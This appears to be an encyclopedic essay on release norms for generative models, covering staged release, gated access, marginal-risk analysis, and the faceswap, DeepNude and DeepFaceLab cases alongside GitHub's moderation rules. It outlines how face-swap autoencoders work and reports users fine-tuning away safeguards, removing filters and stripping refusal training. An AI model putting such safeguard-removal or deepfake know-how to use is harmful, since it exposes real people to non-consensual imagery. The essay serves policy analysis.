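# Release norms for open generative models since 2017: staged release, gated access and the removal of code and weights

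## What can be released, what can be withheld, and how to judge the effect

A generative model is a computer program trained on many examples to produce new images, speech or text. Release norms are the rules and habits that guide developers in deciding how much of a model to publish, when, and to whom. Some developers publish everything on the day they finish. Others use staged release, publishing a system in steps with testing or observation in between, or gated access, giving the code or the model itself only to approved applicants. The norms also cover when a developer withdraws a model or a host takes one down. Hosts are services such as GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai that store and distribute code and models.

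The question of what to release became practical in 2017, when code for swapping faces in video appeared on Reddit. Machine learning researchers had a strong habit of openness. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) attribute this habit to a desire to spread the benefits of research widely and to let scientists check and extend one another's work. The habit now applied to tools that could also be used for fraud, propaganda and non-consensual intimate imagery, which means real or synthetic sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

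### The parts of a model

A developer can publish a model in pieces, and each piece helps different people. The research paper explains the method well enough for a strong team to rebuild the system, but most readers can do very little with it. Source code saves work mainly for people of moderate skill, since experts could reconstruct it from the paper. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe a "Goldilocks zone" in which publication makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. The training data lets outsiders train their own version, trace a bias to its origin, or check whether test questions were in the training set.

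A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model without paying to train it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, at around $6 million of rented computing. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its data and code are public.

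Publishing weights is irreversible. The developer and the hosts can together stop new downloads, but existing copies still work, and their owners can share them or fine-tune them, which means training them further on new data. Fine-tuning can add abilities, and it can weaken safeguards against harmful use, such as filters or training to refuse certain requests. By default, the developer doesn't see how copies are used, shared or changed.

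With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's machines and people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can log, limit and filter requests, and close accounts. A hosted service may still spread misuse further than a download does, because its users need no skill. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of synthetic faces, which specialists could make for well over a year before websites offered them to everybody, ready for use in fake accounts.

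### Solaiman's scale

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, arranged these possibilities on a six-level scale of openness. The scale draws on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. In the table below, an API (application programming interface) is a channel through which other software sends requests to the model.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
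|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement and selected samples | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Simple use through a website or chat service | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Use by other software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | Meta's OPT-175B |
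| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Staged release is a schedule rather than a degree of access, so it fits a little awkwardly in this list. GPT-2 began as a staged release and is now downloadable. Gating has no level of its own in the list. Solaiman treats it as a separate choice that a developer can combine with a website, an API or a download. On a website or an API, the developer can later revoke an approval. With a download, gating depends on each approved person keeping the file private, and Solaiman considers it an unreliable technical mechanism in that case, though still a barrier. A use-restricting licence, which allows copying and modification but forbids listed uses, has a similar weakness because the developer can rarely see when someone breaks it.

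More open releases make outside audits and research easier, but they also make harm harder to control. When releases are more closed, a few rich companies decide how the systems behave and who may study them.

The scale describes what is available, which can differ a good deal from what people can use. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight language model, counts as downloadable, but Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running even a version with reduced numerical precision would require at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many image generators, which also count as downloadable, run on an iPhone or a MacBook.

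### The comparison with software flaws

When OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, it called the plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer-security term for the practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor confirms the flaw, ranks it against other work and prepares a repair, usually a patch to the code. Then the parties publish the flaw and the repair, and users install the patch. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the handbook of a centre that helps coordinate such reports, describes the aim as reducing attackers' advantage while the repair is under way. It also warns that the flaw may not stay secret, because a leak becomes more likely with each additional party and week, and other people can find the same flaw.

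Deadlines stop vendors from leaving reported flaws unrepaired. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for serious flaws in widely used software, long gave vendors 90 days. By the end of July 2019 it had published 1,585 repaired flaws and 66 unrepaired ones, a repair rate of 96%, according to Mayersen in *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero*. Vendors finished nearly all the repairs within the 90 days or a 14-day grace period. In software there is almost always a repair to wait for, but installing it takes more time. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes a 2021 rule that gave users another 30 days to install a patch when the vendor had met the deadline.

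Delaying disclosure of a flaw makes sense only while nobody else finds it, and both Project Zero and Anthropic have shortened their deadlines. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, and it will shorten the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. One reason, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), is the greater chance that several parties, some of them malicious, will use language models to find the same flaw during the embargo. Anthropic made a similar argument when it cut its own deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) says the change applies to reports sent from January 2027. Vendors objected to a sudden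 switch at Project Zero. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, they feared that unrepaired flaws would be exposed, that worse flaws from other sources would be neglected, and that vendors would give up.

So delaying release helps when a fix is coming and others are not about to make the same discovery independently. For generative models there is often no fix, which is Shevlane and Dafoe's central point.

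### Why a convincing fake often has no repair

Shevlane and Dafoe ask how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or learned it from one another, or if they lack the skill and money to apply it. Defenders gain a lot only if the publication tells them something new, enough people then work on a solution, a solution exists, and it can spread at a bearable cost.

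Software flaws meet these conditions unusually well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in door locks meet them poorly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using a master-key system.

Fakes are more like the locks, because no vendor can send out an update for the weakness they exploit. In one fraud that Shevlane and Dafoe cite, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is useful and deeply rooted. Telling the public to be suspicious may also lead people to stop believing true information.

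A public generator can help defenders train software to detect fakes, which is partly why a University of Washington team published Grover, a generator of false news articles. But the team also found that Grover articles that had passed a screening by the detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same screening. Detectors can also be hard to deploy. To catch the faked executive, a detector might have to monitor telephone calls, and it would sometimes flag genuine ones. Detection may not help victims of faked intimate images, who can suffer even if every viewer knows that the picture is synthetic.

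Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws. Their argument is theoretical, based on comparisons between fields and a handful of incidents, and they don't measure harm. They also deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, so research that increases misuse on balance could still be worth publishing.

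They reject the popular excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway, and say researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right as a principle for setting norms, since otherwise every laboratory could justify publishing by pointing to another. But it doesn't help us judge what a particular delay achieved, because the most important fact for that is when another group published.

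### What else a delay can buy

When there is no patch to wait for, a delay has to allow time for some other protection. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention technology platforms learning to identify cloned voices and telephone companies making it harder to fake a caller's number. They also divide the choice between open and closed release into smaller decisions about what to release, when, and how to distribute it.

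Content runs from a finished program through code, data and weights to a paper, and the author of a paper can vary its detail or leave out ideas for harmful uses. Distribution can be public, or limited to applicants, to people who have passed an audit, or to research groups that trust one another. The options for timing differ in what ends the wait:

- A timed release has a fixed date.
- Under periodic evaluation the developer reconsiders at intervals, for instance every two months, in the light of progress on defences.
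- An evented release waits for something to happen outside, such as another group's replication of the work.
- A staged release brings out more powerful versions one after another, on a timetable or in response to events.

Ovadya and Whittlestone argue for acting early because of what they call the access ratchet. Once a technique is easy to use and has proved profitable for abusers, access to it generally can't be reversed. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in live video, had existed for three years by 2019 without anyone turning it into an easy product, and its inventors had not shared their code. This is consistent with the idea that withholding code slows misuse, but a shortage of engineers or of interest would also explain it. Ovadya and Whittlestone do not recommend any one option, and they acknowledge several obstacles. Some groups will publish regardless of what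 others agree. Progress may come in steps so small that no single one looks dangerous. Even a public warning can alert attackers to a use they had not thought of.

### Marginal risk

How much harm a release does depends on what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues build their framework on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what was possible with other available tools, whether those are closed models or a web search. An open language model may supply accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but if Wikipedia has the same information the release has added little. The framework has six steps, each with its own demand for evidence:

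1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish the existing risk, with evidence of how often and how easily the misuse occurs in the absence of open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, takedown services and criminal law, and how well they work.
4. Show the marginal risk. This takes a comparison with the older tools, or real incidents, in which the open model made the misuse easier or worse or got past a defence that used to hold.
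5. Assess how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, with new measures or altered ones, including measures that use the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how capable models will become and how attackers will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to intimate imagery and found considerable marginal risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women using earlier techniques. Open image models could also be fine-tuned on a particular person, after which someone with no expertise could make as many images as they liked. Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop the general models from spreading, but feasible to act against versions tailored for abuse.

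A February 2024 assessment rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low. Attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model. The rating assumed that better models would not give attackers an advantage over defenders. By November 2026, Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in software where it had once found a few a year. Its account covers language models in general and does not isolate the effect of open weights, but the 2024 rating plainly needs to be redone.

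Kapoor and colleagues judged six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete by these standards. They say these studies are insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, though they do not call them wrong. The framework does not weigh benefits against harms or account for the drawbacks of not releasing a model, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has foreseen. The choice of baseline can also determine the result. If each of ten successive models is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each passes when compared with its predecessor, even though the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

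### Five questions for each case

Judging the effect of delaying, restricting or removing a model means finding out how much time the restriction gained, what anyone did with that time, what misuse people observed beyond what was already possible, how many copies survived a removal, and who lost access.

The time gained by withholding something runs from the decision to hold it back until a comparable model or a copy is public. Suppose a developer finishes a speech model in January and plans to withhold it for nine months, but another laboratory publishes a comparable one in July. The time gained is six months, because a fraudster can use the rival model for the remaining three. If someone had leaked the weights after three weeks, the time gained would have been three weeks. A rival model that requires a room of expensive processors is not comparable, for most people, to one that runs on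 a laptop. If the developer's announcement prompted the rival to start work, silence might have gained more time.

Delaying a model's release by six months protects nobody after the delay ends, unless someone has used the time to prepare. Evidence of preparation includes test results, a stronger safeguard, a detector that a bank has received, or an agreement with the platforms where fakes circulate.

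Records of misuse will nearly always be too low for open-weight models, because no one monitors the private computers they run on. An absence of recorded misuse is also weak evidence of safety because, as Ovadya and Whittlestone point out, nobody may have built an easy-to-use product yet. Where misuse did occur, the model's effect is judged against the tools that the same people already had.

Counts of surviving copies are also minimums. A project's code or weights are usually stored and shared in an online folder called a repository, and other users can make a fork, a copy that they develop independently. After a removal, investigators can count public forks and re-uploads, but not the files on private disks.

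The people who lose access are the easiest to overlook. Kapoor and colleagues describe researchers who need models without filters because they simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Hospitals may be unable to send patient data to a developer's servers, so they need a model they can run themselves. Other scientists cannot repeat an experiment because the company that hosted the model has retired it.

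## The faceswap project: rules written by volunteers

In November 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name for pornographic videos altered to show the faces of famous women. The name now covers any video in which software replaces one person's likeness with another's. He also posted his code, which soon spread beyond Reddit. *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F\*\*ked* (Cole, 2017) reported on the videos on 11 December. Eight days later, according to RepositoryStats' *deepfakes / faceswap*, programmers created the GitHub repository that became the faceswap project. The code had been on GitHub for seven weeks when Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, a date given in *The State of Deepfakes*, a survey by the detection company Deeptrace (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019).

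The Faceswap founders complained on an early version of the repository's front page that an earlier GitHub copy seemed inactive, with simple bugs left unfixed for days. They had named their account after the Reddit user, though they were not him, and offered to give him the account if he wanted to lead the project.

Academic groups were more careful. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics researcher, said in 2019 that his group never published its code because it was too dangerous. But amateurs didn't need that code. They made most of the world's amateur deepfakes with code from eight GitHub repositories, all versions of the original Reddit code, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

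### One encoder, two decoders

The original program trains a new model for each pair of people. The model's encoder reduces a small picture of a face to a list of numbers, and its decoder redraws the picture from those numbers. Training adjusts both parts until the copy resembles the original.

The two people share an encoder, E, but have separate decoders, D_A and D_B. For every photograph x of person A, training reduces the difference between x and D_A(E(x)). It does the same with D_B for photographs of person B. Because both decoders use E's output, that output tends to capture what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as expression, lighting and the angle of the head. Each decoder learns what its own person looks like.

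To swap faces, the program takes a video frame of A and computes D_B(E(x)), which gives B's face with A's expression. It then pastes that face into the frame and repeats the process for the rest of the video.

This is a small job for machine learning. The model has to learn two faces rather than faces in general, and the original pictures were only 64 pixels wide. The early Faceswap page linked to a download of about 300 megabytes that held the whole project, training pictures and a trained model. A gaming graphics card could run it. Since users could train their own weights at home, the developers could not control the technique by keeping a central set of weights private. They could only influence what the code did and whom they helped to use it.

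### The project's rules

The developers published a statement of acceptable uses on the repository's front page. In an older version, headed "Faceswap is not porn", they rule out making pornography, changing faces without consent, hiding the use of the software, and any illicit, unethical or questionable purpose. The proper uses they list include experiments, social and political commentary, and films. A more recent version is headed "FaceSwap has ethical uses", and "inappropriate content" replaces "porn" in the list of prohibited uses. In both versions, the developers promise zero tolerance of unethical use.

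The project's chat server is "safe for work". Moderators ban people for discussing sexual content there and refuse technical help to anyone trying to make it.

The code is released under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone run, copy and change the program for any purpose. Anyone who distributes a changed version must pass on the same rights. Free-software advocates call the right to run a program for any purpose "Freedom 0". The developers are therefore asking people not to do things that the licence allows. If someone ignores the request, the developers can exclude that person from the community but can't withdraw the right to use the code.

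### Interviews with eleven members

In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) describe in detail how such developers reason. They do not name the project they studied, but its history, licence, chat server and public statement match faceswap's. They chose it as an extreme case because its ethical issues were severe and its leaders had taken a public position on them.

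David Gray Widder, the first author, wrote a recruitment message with the project's leaders, and one of them posted it on the chat server. Eleven people completed interviews, all of them men and most from the United States and Europe. The most common age group was 35 to 44. Median experience was seven years in programming, two in AI and two with the project. Some participants developed or tested the code, some helped users or moderated discussions, and others used the program as hobbyists or professionals.

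Widder interviewed them one at a time, most by conference call for between 30 and 93 minutes and two by text chat for accessibility. He wrote notes after each interview and discussed emerging themes with his colleagues every week. He then sorted transcript passages by theme, and went through the whole set again when new themes appeared. The team also observed the chat server and work on GitHub.

The sample suits a study of reasoning inside the project because it includes people with power over the rules, who disagreed with one another about several of them. But people who used the program for pornography had good reason not to answer a leader's message on a server that would ban them. Widder and colleagues warn that what people say in interviews may differ from what they do, and that open-source communities vary too much for easy generalisation. They also attribute views to "some" or "many"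 participants without giving numbers.

Participants gave both moral and practical reasons for the rules. Many stressed consent, although one thought it acceptable to make sexual images of someone without consent as long as nobody shared them. Participants were also concerned about the project's reputation. The project depended on Google and GitHub, but Google had dropped it from search results and GitHub had put its repository behind a login page. One leader said the public statement was a response to these measures.

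### The case against building in restrictions

The project's leaders considered a filter to recognise and refuse pornographic material, and a visible or hidden watermark to identify the results as deepfakes. They decided against technical restrictions, and participants defended that position in several ways.

Many participants thought the GPL left them powerless. One leader said users were free to use the software and "we can't do anything about that." Another participant said the licence could not be reversed once it covered the code. This is nearly right in practice, because changing the licence would need the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous, and copies already released would keep their old terms. But Widder and colleagues point out that the leader who regretted his lack of control had helped to choose the licence.

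The GPL also allows developers to include a filter, though it gives other people the right to remove it. Freedom 0 therefore explains why the developers could not legally forbid pornographic use, but not why they added no technical obstacle to it. A moderator worried that giving up open source would "kill the project" by depriving it of free help and ideas. That is a serious objection to a new licence, but the developers could have added a filter without changing the licence.

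Other participants held that the software was a neutral tool. One contributor said you can't blame the people who make the paint, and several made the same comparison with Photoshop. The project's fundraising text, as reproduced by ecosyste.ms, similarly distinguishes creating deepfakes from creating the software for them. The design of the tool may still affect how many abusive videos people make, even though the maker of each video is responsible for it.

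The project's own statement is evidence against neutrality. The developers write that the world outside academia ignored face-swapping until one person put the scattered code together into a working program, and that people immediately used it for pornography. Journalists noticed a similar change in January 2018, when forum members released an easier program called FakeApp. The Next Web (2018) reported that technical difficulty had previously kept most amateurs away. In VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created as a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*, the reporter recalls that soon after FakeApp appeared, every fake-porn enthusiast seemed to be making videos. These reports are impressions rather than counts, and the forum was growing anyway, but they fit the developers' account.

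Widder made the same point on an Open Source Initiative podcast, saying that you can throw a gun like a Frisbee and kill someone with a Frisbee, but that each object makes one of those uses much easier than the other.

Many participants also believed that deepfakes were inevitable. They said that people would use a rival project if theirs disappeared, and that a ban would push the code underground. One recalled that after GitHub removed a program used by music pirates, copies spread widely.

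It is hard to dispute that face-swapping software would have existed anyway, since faceswap had several competitors and its developers had adapted some of their models from elsewhere. It is less clear that the software would have become good and easy to use as quickly. The faceswap developers built a graphical interface, and Gitpedia's *deepfakes/faceswap* lists installers from December 2025 that fetch the missing components and create a desktop shortcut. Someone else might have done this work, but Widder argues that open-source projects are short of labour, so one volunteer's choice to work on something else can slow them down.

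Some participants conceded that stopping would "delay" development but treated this as a reason not to stop. Staged release and gated access are meant to achieve just such a delay. The interviews give no way to estimate how long the delay would have been. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to the excuse that someone else will publish anyway also applies here.

The practical objection to a filter was that anyone could read the source code and remove the filter. As one participant noted, a website that makes deepfakes on its own server can block nude pictures, but faceswap runs on the user's computer. Some participants also disliked the idea of forcing restrictions onto other people's computers.

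One participant disagreed with the practical objection. He thought that people who wanted abusive pornography mostly cared about the result, not how the program worked, so a restriction would stop many of them, though it would not stop very good programmers. Widder agrees and calls such a restriction a speed bump. He argues that preventing even 10% of harmful uses, an illustrative figure, would matter to the people spared.

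Only one good programmer has to remove the filter and share the result. After that, the filter's effect depends on how easily everyone else can find the altered version. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a site where people shared sexual deepfakes and taught each other to make them. It examines 1,229 posts in 25 guides and tutorial threads, and reports that the community got around protections that developers had built into their tools. This is evidence against relying on filters to stop determined users who help one another. The finding doesn't cover the people Widder has in mind, who met a filter and gave up before they found such a community.

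A project leader argued that if he added restrictions, someone would make a fork without them and everyone would move there. He said the new community would lack the old one's ethical guidelines and moderators, so the restrictions would reduce the project's influence.

This assumes that the guidelines influence the people who would leave. Someone who wants help with pornography already risks a ban, so the project has little influence over him. Losing people would matter more if the filter also blocked harmless work and drove away ordinary users, or if some newcomers read the rules and changed their minds about making abusive videos. The interviews include no such newcomer. RepositoryStats counted 13,333 forks in 2025, even though the project had no filter. Many may be unmodified copies, but the number shows how easy it is to start a fork.

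Participants had two further reasons for thinking restrictions unnecessary. Some hoped that more deepfakes would teach the public not to trust video, which they compared to inoculation. Others thought the effort required and the poor quality of most results would prevent serious harm, though the project's leaders were working to improve the realism. Both arguments are mainly about deception, but viewers of sexual deepfakes often know the videos are fake, as Han and colleagues note, and the victims still suffer.

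### Harm from how software is built and harm from how people use it

Widder and colleagues distinguish implementation harms from use-based harms. Implementation harms, such as bias in a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, come from faulty code, methods or data, and developers can fix them without changing what the software is for. Use-based harms come from what people use the software for, so better code does not remove them. For example, a face-swapping program with fewer flaws can be used to make more convincing non-consensual pornography.

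Open source is much better suited to dealing with implementation harms than with harmful uses, because outsiders can inspect the code and trace a bad line to the person who wrote it. One participant described a closed-source program, built on the original face-swapping code, in which the author had hidden software that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. In an open project, other programmers could have found it. But publishing the code doesn't reveal who runs it or what they make, and the freedom to copy it also helps abusers.

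Widder and colleagues call this a continuum, since design affects use. A missing filter, for instance, is partly a matter of design and partly a matter of use. Developers can also learn how people use their software. One faceswap leader said that crash reports sometimes showed him that people were making pornography with the program. He tried not to read those details, because the reports helped him fix bugs. He acknowledged that one could argue for banning these users as soon as he saw what they were doing, but he gave improving the software priority over enforcing the rule.

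### Refusing help when others offer it

The project's leaders described refusing support as their best means of control. This is plausible because the software was difficult to use, and help from experienced users could save a beginner a lot of time. Refusing support works less well when the beginner can get the same help elsewhere.

By late 2023, people turned away by faceswap's moderators could easily find help elsewhere. MrDeepFakes had grown out of the banned Reddit forum, and Han and colleagues counted 4,666 discussion threads in its section on creation tools, 57% of all the threads they collected. The site held about 43,000 sexual deepfake videos, which had more than 1.5 billion views in total. Those totals cover videos made with any software, so they don't measure faceswap's contribution. They also don't show how many people gave up after its moderators turned them away.

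MrDeepFakes claimed to allow only deepfakes of celebrities and set minimum social media follower counts, but 271 of the 1,942 people whom Han and colleagues investigated fell well below them. The site also banned depictions of rape, abuse and humiliation, yet searches for terms related to violence and abuse returned 1,017 videos.

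## DeepNude, DeepFaceLab and GitHub's removal of repositories

Faceswap's moderators had some power over beginners because the program was hard to use, but DeepNude was easy to use. Its anonymous maker released it for Windows and Linux on 23 June 2019. Given one photograph of a clothed woman, the program took about 30 seconds to produce a picture in which she appeared naked. The free version put a large watermark over the picture, while the $50 version put only a "FAKE" stamp in one corner, which a buyer could crop out.

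Motherboard's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* (2019) was the first press report on DeepNude. The reporters tried the app on dozens of photos and found the results passably realistic when a woman in a bikini faced the camera in good light. A skilled editor could already do the same in Photoshop in several minutes, so the app's marginal risk came mostly from people without that skill.

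DeepNude's maker, who called himself Alberto, told Motherboard that he had wondered whether the program could hurt someone. He decided that the program wouldn't change much, and said, "If I don't do it, someone else will do it in a year." By that estimate, keeping the app to himself would have delayed the release of a similar program by a year.

### From launch to removal

Motherboard's report came out on 26 June, and Alberto withdrew the app the next day because, he said, "the probability that people will misuse it is too high" (Thalen, 2019, *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos*). He also predicted that some copies would circulate anyway.

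Many people already had a copy of DeepNude. *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI*, a newsletter article, says it was downloaded more than 500,000 times before the withdrawal and dates its release to March. Mic's *An app that makes deepfake nudes was shut down by its creator* says DeepNude had appeared online a few months earlier but had no public app until 23 June. Half a million downloads in four days seems high for a little-known program, but even a tenth of that would have left 50,000 copies on private computers.

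Alberto initially had more control over his program than the faceswap developers had over theirs, because faceswap users train their own models, whereas DeepNude relied on a single model that Alberto had trained on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women. According to The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019), the app downloaded the 2.1 gigabytes of weights from an online store after installation. It also changed a few short strings of bytes in the weights before using them, probably to prevent other programs from running the same weights. Once the store closed, new installations of the original app could not download the model, but people who had installed it earlier still had the weights and included them in the copies they shared.

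By the following week, The Register had learned that hundreds of people were sharing cracked copies of the paid version, some containing malware. Programmers had fixed bugs and removed the automatic "fake" label. One server on the chat service Discord had attracted more than 20,000 people who wanted the software, although Discord said it would shut down such servers when it identified them. Other programmers had reverse-engineered the app and put open versions on GitHub, so the withdrawal had delayed the software's spread by a few days at most.

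GitHub had removed several of the open versions of DeepNude by 9 July, when Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019) relayed Motherboard's report. Motherboard reported that one removed repository contained an unfinished reconstruction of the app and another contained only its core algorithm, without a user interface. MobyGeek's *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women* says that DeepNude's own maker ran one of the removed repositories. If so, he published code within two weeks of deciding that the app was too dangerous to sell.

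In *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn’t the Software*, Alptraum (2019) reported on 16 July that open copies of the software had resurfaced on GitHub after the removal.

### A pornography rule applied to code

GitHub told Motherboard that the project had broken its rule against sexually obscene content. The rule prohibited posting pornography but allowed nudity and sexual material in some settings, such as education and art. It did not mention software that makes pornography.

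One commenter on Slashdot pointed out that the program itself contained nothing obscene, and the rule did fit the case badly. Another asked whether GitHub would now delete the office suite LibreOffice because someone could make pornography with it. That comparison is much weaker, because people use an office suite for many things and, as another commenter replied, DeepNude did only one.

GitHub also said that it does not proactively monitor what users post but investigates reports of abuse. Three GitHub staff members, Tucker, Coogan and Pace (2024), write in *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* that GitHub flags some spam automatically but relies on human reviewers for other violations, because the same code can serve good and bad purposes. Moderators cannot edit a file or hide part of a project, so they have to act on the whole repository. Disabling a repository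 can break other programs that depend on its code.

For that reason GitHub has several measures short of removal. It can leave a project out of its recommendations, show a warning, block access in one country, or make visitors log in first, as it did with the faceswap repository. Removing a widely used component could break other software, but that risk is much smaller for a finished undressing app, which other programs have little reason to depend on.

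GitHub also used suspension to get developers to change their projects. In late 2022 it suspended a popular program for running the image model Stable Diffusion, according to *GitHub on 2024 Dirty Dozen List* (2024) by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American advocacy group that campaigns against pornography. The program had offered links to add-on files that helped users make sexual images of people who appeared to be minors. GitHub restored it in early 2023, after the developers had removed the links. NCOSE complained that people could still reach the links through GitHub.

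NCOSE says it reported numerous repositories to GitHub in November 2023, followed up on each report in December, and received only automated replies. In February 2024, more than four years after the ban, it found what it identified as the original DeepNude code on GitHub.

### The 2024 rule on tools

In April 2024 GitHub proposed a rule on the software itself in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*. The rule bars projects built to make non-consensual intimate imagery or disinformation with synthetic media, and also projects that support or encourage this, or even hint at it. GitHub said it was acting then because of the year's elections and several prominent cases of fake intimate images. It took comments for 30 days, and the rule came into force on 21 May.

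The rule separates projects directed at abuse from dual-use projects, which have both harmful and legitimate applications. GitHub took this distinction from its malware policy. After a similar consultation in 2021, it had confirmed that security researchers could post exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, to demonstrate the flaw or test a system's defences. It prohibited using the site to carry out active attacks. Likewise, a researcher may now publish a face-swapping method on GitHub, but a developer may not present the same method as a way to make fake pornography of a classmate.

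The comparison helps moderators sort projects, but the benefits of publishing exploit code don't carry over well to fake imagery. GitHub argues that researchers who study exploit code can build tools to detect malware and defend against it. Detection helps the victims of fake nudes much less. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) cite a study of public attitudes in which people considered pornographic deepfakes no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional.

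Moderators also have less evidence of how an undressing program is used, because it runs on somebody's computer at home, whereas an attack that runs through GitHub happens partly on GitHub's own service. GitHub therefore has to judge a project largely by how its developers describe it. In the text available in May 2026, GitHub says it may consider how developers have configured and marketed a project, its documentation, the outside sites it links to, and the kind of support the maintainers give. The faceswap maintainers' refusal to help pornographers would count in the project's favour.

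In 2025 GitHub proposed a separate policy on synthetic media and AI tools, which would also cover child sexual abuse material and violent extremist content. The 2026 text prohibits tools for making those two kinds of material and non-consensual intimate imagery, but it doesn't mention disinformation. GitHub has also removed the clause on tools from its disinformation policy, which now covers only what users post.

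### What developers objected to

GitHub had invited comments on the page where it proposed the change, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, and most of the developers who replied disliked the rule. One commenter asked whether it would ban Stable Diffusion, since people often train small add-on models that let it depict a particular person. GitHub replied that general-purpose tools could stay. The commenter had anticipated this answer and argued that the exemption would make the rule largely ineffective, because people commonly use Stable Diffusion to make deepfakes.

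This objection is a strong reason to doubt that the rule could end the abuse, but GitHub claimed only that the rule would significantly limit mass access to tools configured for harm. Finding a general model, an add-on and instructions takes more work than downloading a finished undressing app. How much more depends on what other sites offer, including ready-made models of real people.

Another commenter asked what would happen if a developer marketed the same tool as something else. GitHub partly addresses this by considering context, since moderators can look beyond the front page to the links and the help that maintainers give. But a project is much harder to classify if its developer deletes every mention of pornography and says nothing more. The rule may still do some good then, because a page that no longer advertises undressing is harder for newcomers to find.

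One developer complained that GitHub was inconsistent because it was acting against AI tools after declining to remove programs for cheating in online games, which he considered purely harmful. GitHub thanked him for the feedback and said it was not planning further changes. Others wanted GitHub to act against the images instead of the tools, or to leave the question to governments. But the images mostly circulate outside GitHub, which hosts the tools. Ding and Suresh add that acting only after an image appears leaves the victim to find and report it, while new images keep coming.

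The commenter also asked about "uncensored" models, which have had their refusal training removed, saying that researchers use them to study bias and writers may want them for fiction. GitHub said the rule would not generally affect these models unless someone had built a project specifically for intimate imagery or disinformation. According to Tucker and colleagues, GitHub answered questions during the consultation but did not change the text.

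### DeepFaceLab

The most informative dispute was over DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program by a developer known as iperov. Ding and Suresh call it the most popular generator of non-consensual intimate imagery, and report that 17,200 GitHub users had bookmarked it with a star. On the program's page, *DeepFaceLab*, iperov lists other users, including a film effects artist and several YouTube channels that make celebrity parodies, and warns that the program has no button to "make everything ok" and that beginners will have to study.

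Much of that study took place on the sexual deepfake site MrDeepFakes. NCOSE says that people could reach the DeepFaceLab guide only through that site, and that GitHub was among the ten sites that sent MrDeepFakes the most visitors in February 2024. The links on DeepFaceLab's page therefore led beginners from a code repository to experienced makers of fake pornography, providing some of the help that faceswap's moderators refused to give.

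In the consultation thread, iperov wrote that GitHub would remove his repository in three days, although it had no working direct links to intimate content. GitHub's staff replied that they did not want to drive out research and had contacted him hoping to cooperate. They asked for some changes, offered more time, and explained that projects should no longer link to sites that promote and distribute non-consensual intimate imagery. After the rule came into force, he reported that GitHub's support team wanted him to remove his links to MrDeepFakes, and protested that the links led only to the site's forum.

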